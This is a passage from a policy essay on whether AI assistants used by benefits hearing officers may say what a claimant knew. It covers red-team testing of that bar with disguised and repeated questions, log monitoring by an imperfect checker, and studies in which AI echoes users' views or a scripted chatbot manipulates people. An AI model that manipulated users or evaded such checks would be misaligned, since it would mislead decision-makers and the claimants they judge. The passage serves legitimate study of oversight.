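| "A worker with these forms and payslips would realise the figure was wrong." | Allowed | Depends how closely the example copies her case | Allowed |
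| "She could have been unaware of the error." | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| "She could not have been unaware of the error." | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Her own message to the colleague, quoted | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| "All four figures match her take-home pay." | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The group statistic passes all three because it describes other people, and the majority in *Diaz* justified similar testimony on that ground. A drafter could extend the inference ban to statements about people like Ms Hale, as Justice Gorsuch's reading of Rule 704(b) would. But then the assistant could not report that half of the claimants who tested the form had misread the question, which might be the strongest evidence in her favour.

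A hypothetical that copies the facts of the case is easier to put to software than to a witness. A lawyer must put it to a psychiatrist in front of an opponent, but a hearing officer can type in the facts with no opponent present, leave out the name and one detail, and ask what such a worker would have realised.

The question about what is possible causes a different problem. If the officer asks whether Ms Hale could have been unaware of the error, the necessity test lets the assistant say yes but not no, so the officer could take a refusal to mean no. The assistant would therefore have to refuse every time. A judge in *West* suggested asking instead whether an illness "in and of itself" shows that a person cannot see that an act is wrong. The equivalent here would be to ask whether a match with take-home pay shows, by itself, that a claimant misread the form. The assistant could answer no,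 which would be useful to an official, without saying anything about Ms Hale.

None of the three drafts controls which facts come first or what tone the summary takes. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon, each with an AI summary of the customer reviews and some of the reviews. The summaries recommended nothing but still moved people's opinions, and negative summaries did so more than positive ones. The order mattered most. Whichever source people saw first anchored their judgment, and only the reviews could shift an opinion formed from the other source. Shopping is very different from judging fraud, but the experiment suggests that the officer should read Ms Hale's documents before any summary of them.

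### Testing a system before anyone uses it

Judges enforce Rule 704(b) after the event, by upholding an objection or reading a transcript. An agency can test software with thousands of questions before it handles a real case. Checking for forbidden statements is also much easier than checking whether a system judges people correctly. Nobody can say for certain what a past claimant knew, but lawyers can read an answer and usually agree on whether it states that she knew.

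Testers would need invented case files, some pointing to fraud, some to a mistake and some to neither. For each file, they would ask the forbidden question directly and then in disguise, for example by requesting a group statistic, an answer to a hypothetical that copies the case, a score out of ten, a draft ruling, or a guess at what a strict colleague would decide. They would also press the system over several messages. They would include an equal number of permitted requests, such as putting payslips in date order or explaining the legal test, to measure how much useful help the bar prevents. They would also compare summaries of paired files that differ only in the claimant's name or ethnicity, to check whether those details change the wording.

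Testers should ask the system every question several times and in several wordings, because repeating or rewording a question can change the answer, as Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges* warns.

The report on such a test should give, for each kind of wording, the share of forbidden requests that got a forbidden answer and the share of permitted requests that the system refused. A system that fails on 1 in 1,000 direct questions and 120 in 1,000 copied hypotheticals has an average failure rate of about 6%, which is far from its rate on either kind. At a failure rate of 2%, an official who rewords the question ten times has about an 18% chance of getting an answer, assuming that the attempts are independent. A perfect score doesn't mean that a system never fails, because one that fails on 1% of requests still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 without a failure.

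Test results for one model are a poor guide to how another will perform. *Silicon Formalism* tested several OpenAI models on a case about which place's law governed an accident. GPT-5 followed the law in every decision, o4-mini in 79% of them and GPT-4.1 in 50%. The agency would therefore have to repeat the test whenever its supplier changed the model. The supplier should not see the questions in advance, since it could train the system to answer them correctly.

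### Reading the logs

An agency can also keep a log of every question and answer. In Pakistan, Mehmood and colleagues could sort judges' requests by type because the judges used a platform the researchers had built, and Brazil's courts must already log their use of generative AI. Logs would show when an official keeps asking for a verdict indirectly. They would also show which way a judge was leaning before the ruling, so a court would have to limit who may read them, and probably keep them from any government department that is a party to the case.

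Nobody could read all the logs of a large agency, so another program would have to pick out suspicious answers, and it may be less accurate in use than in testing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a program that looks for manipulation in chatbot conversations. The version chosen as the best of nine agreed with the correct labels 92% of the time on a sample of 90 messages. In the experiment that followed, agreement fell to about 80%.

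Suppose a checker is right 80% of the time and that 200 of an assistant's 10,000 answers break the bar. The checker catches 160 of the 200 but also flags 1,960 permitted answers, so only about one flag in 13 is a real breach. The agency could still use the checker to decide which logs a person should read first, but not to punish anyone automatically.

### The chatbot on the officer's own phone

Tests and logs don't cover a chatbot that an officer uses privately. Of the 112 federal judges who answered the Northwestern survey, 28.6% had used ChatGPT at least occasionally in their work, and 24.1% had no official policy on AI in their chambers, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026). Several were unsure what their own staff did with AI.

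Applying the bar to the company that makes the chatbot would be a poor solution, because the company cannot tell a hearing officer from a novelist, a law student or a defence lawyer preparing for trial. Ms Hale might paste in the agency's letter and ask whether what she did counts as fraud, and a chatbot that refused to discuss her state of mind would leave her worse off.

The rule would have to bind the officer, and it would be difficult to enforce. Confidentiality rules help a little. The Canadian Press (2026) reports on court guidelines in Canada that tell judges not to give AI tools their draft judgments or notes on current cases. Until the courts have an authorised system of their own, judges must also make sure a tool's settings stop it from learning from what they type. But an officer who describes "a warehouse worker" without giving a name may feel this breaks no confidence. An agency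 would probably do more to discourage private use by offering an approved assistant that is good at everything the bar allows.

### Writing down a view first

If some AI judgments get past a bar, the law could instead try to protect the official's own judgment. Some judges already do this themselves. In Law360's *Judges On AI*, a judge describes studying the issues and forming a preliminary view before reading a law clerk's memo, and treating AI the same way. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Judge Schlegel warns colleagues that turning to AI too early can "quietly magnify confirmation bias".

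In the most relevant experiment, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI also rated each case, and its rating in the third contradicted the statements. Half of the participants saw the AI's rating before giving their own, and the others judged first.

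| Third case, where the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment was correct | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's rating and only 32 were right afterwards, which was not significantly better than the others. Few people accepted the wrong rating, but many seem to have moved to "medium". An official who has to choose between fraud and mistake has no such middle option. In the two cases where the AI was right, people who saw its rating first did much better than those who judged first. Writing down a view first therefore protects people from bad advice but can keep them from benefiting from good advice, and nobody knows whether an AI's advice about states of mind is good or bad.

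Other experiments show a similar trade-off. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making 199 people think before accepting an AI's advice about food. All three reduced reliance on wrong advice, mostly among people who enjoy hard thinking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the three methods also reduced reliance on correct advice. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), people who tried brain teasers alone before getting help did better than those who had help throughout, but the study offered only good help.

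Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85%, and those who worked on the case themselves before consulting it scored 82%, a difference small enough to be chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. Although the AI had instructions to analyse each case independently, its answers seemed to drift towards whatever diagnosis the doctor had already typed in. If Ms Hale's hearing officer enters her own view before asking for the assistant's, the assistant may repeat her view instead of giving an independent one.

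An official may also no longer have a view of her own. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), students sorted images of tissue samples for an invented disease, some with AI advice that was always wrong about one type of sample. On ten such samples, advised students made 2.2 errors on average and unadvised ones 0.7. In a second experiment, people who had worked with the faulty AI kept making its errors without it. An officer who has read an assistant's conclusions in 500 cases may write similar conclusions as her own in the next one.

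A recorded view would still let an appeal body see what the assistant had changed, provided the officer had to date the view, keep it on file and explain any later change. Prison officials in Catalonia don't record a view before using the risk tool RisCanvi, which shows them its assessment and asks them to confirm or modify it. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time, though only about two in ten of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Some of that agreement must be with correct low ratings, but without a view recorded beforehand, nobody can tell how much is deference.

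### Arguing both sides

The assistant could set out the best case that Ms Hale lied and the best case that she made a mistake, without choosing between them. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that most decision aids, even those that make people think first, only explain the machine's own answer. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) describes computer scientist Miller's proposed alternative, in which AI supplies evidence for and against each option and the user draws the conclusion.

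A rule that AI must cover both sides suits a hearing, where a judge expects to hear both. Minnesota Lawyer reports that Judge Rodriguez sometimes has AI look for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument before a hearing. Under such a rule, the AI would also have to look for weaknesses in the defendant's argument.

But two cases of equal length can make a weak accusation look stronger than it is. If the only evidence of fraud is that the figures are wrong, the assistant will still write a fluent paragraph for the agency, and the officer may forget that the agency must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which AI summaries made polarised online discussions seem balanced. The system may also argue one side better than the other, and skilful argument won many of the simulated appeals described earlier. Testers could check for this by asking readers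 which side the assistant favours, and the agency could vary which case comes first. There is little direct evidence that this format improves decisions, and none of these sources tested it on judges.

### Conclusions with reasons and sources

A milder rule would let the assistant say that Ms Hale knew, as long as it gave its reasons and showed the supporting documents. Buchanan proposed much the same solution to the problem of expert opinions.

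Written reasons on their own do not seem to help people spot bad advice. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an AI's written analysis made no significant difference to how accurately people predicted reoffending, or to how often they followed wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and members of the public on decisions about teaching. Wrong suggestions misled both groups, whether the AI gave only a label, written reasons or highlighted passages. Tutors shown only a label were wrong on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, and members of the public on 75.5%.

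Source documents help more, if people open them. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to rely on an AI's verdict on factual claims, with the source documents one click away on the same screen. Participants found the documents the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when the AI also gave a written explanation. In an earlier study that the paper cites, the sources were links to other websites, and people clicked on any of them only 22–28% of the time. A rule on sources should therefore require the AI to show the source passage itself beside each claim.

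That works for a claim about payroll. But no document shows what Ms Hale was thinking, so a source for "she knew" can only support the facts from which her knowledge is inferred. The rule would also have to make the assistant state the generalisation behind that inference, such as "people whose figures stay just under the limit usually know what they are doing". Ms Hale could then respond to it, and the officer could ask where it came from.

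### Telling the claimant

A party can reply to the assistant's answer only if she has seen it. Under a disclosure rule, the officer would give both parties the full answer and the question that produced it, early enough for them to reply before the decision.

Judges may object that they do not disclose what their clerks tell them. But a clerk advises one judge, whereas the same assistant may advise every officer in the state, and the agency accusing Ms Hale may have bought the assistant.

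Disclosure is weak because it relies on people who often cannot use it. Michigan's claimants had a right to appeal but challenged only about one fraud finding in fourteen. A right to rebut a page of fluent reasoning does little for a claimant who never opens the letter, or who works shifts and has no lawyer. Disclosure would do more if the officer could not rely on any conclusion that the claimant had no real chance to answer, even when the claimant fails to attend.

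### Advice that can only help the accused

A rule that allowed only favourable conclusions would spare claimants such as Ms Hale a false accusation by machine, though officials could treat the assistant's silence as an accusation, as the earlier calculation showed. Virginia's risk scores came close to such a rule because they were meant to steer low-risk offenders away from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a simulation suggests that if judges had always followed the recommendations, they would have imposed shorter sentences and imprisoned fewer people, but reoffending would have been slightly higher.

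But when Virginia's judges departed from the scores, as described earlier, they showed Black offenders less leniency. Favourable advice may therefore be least useful to the people officials are most likely to doubt. An agency could reduce this risk by requiring any officer who rejects a favourable conclusion to give written reasons.

### Training and warnings

The lectures in Pakistan led judges to make safer requests, so training can change what officials ask. Whether it changes how they respond to an answer is less clear. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them. People with no protection accepted 71.7% of its steered suggestions. A warning that appeared during the conversation cut this to 53.7%, but a briefing beforehand had no clear effect, and neither did a warning that required a written reply. With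 only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed modest benefits.

An assistant could show such a warning whenever an answer touches on what a claimant knew. The warning might state how often the system has given the opposite answer to the same question, which the agency can measure. Many officials would see it without any preparation. In the Northwestern survey, 45.5% of judges said their courts had provided no AI training. Of the judges who remembered being offered training, nearly three-quarters had attended.
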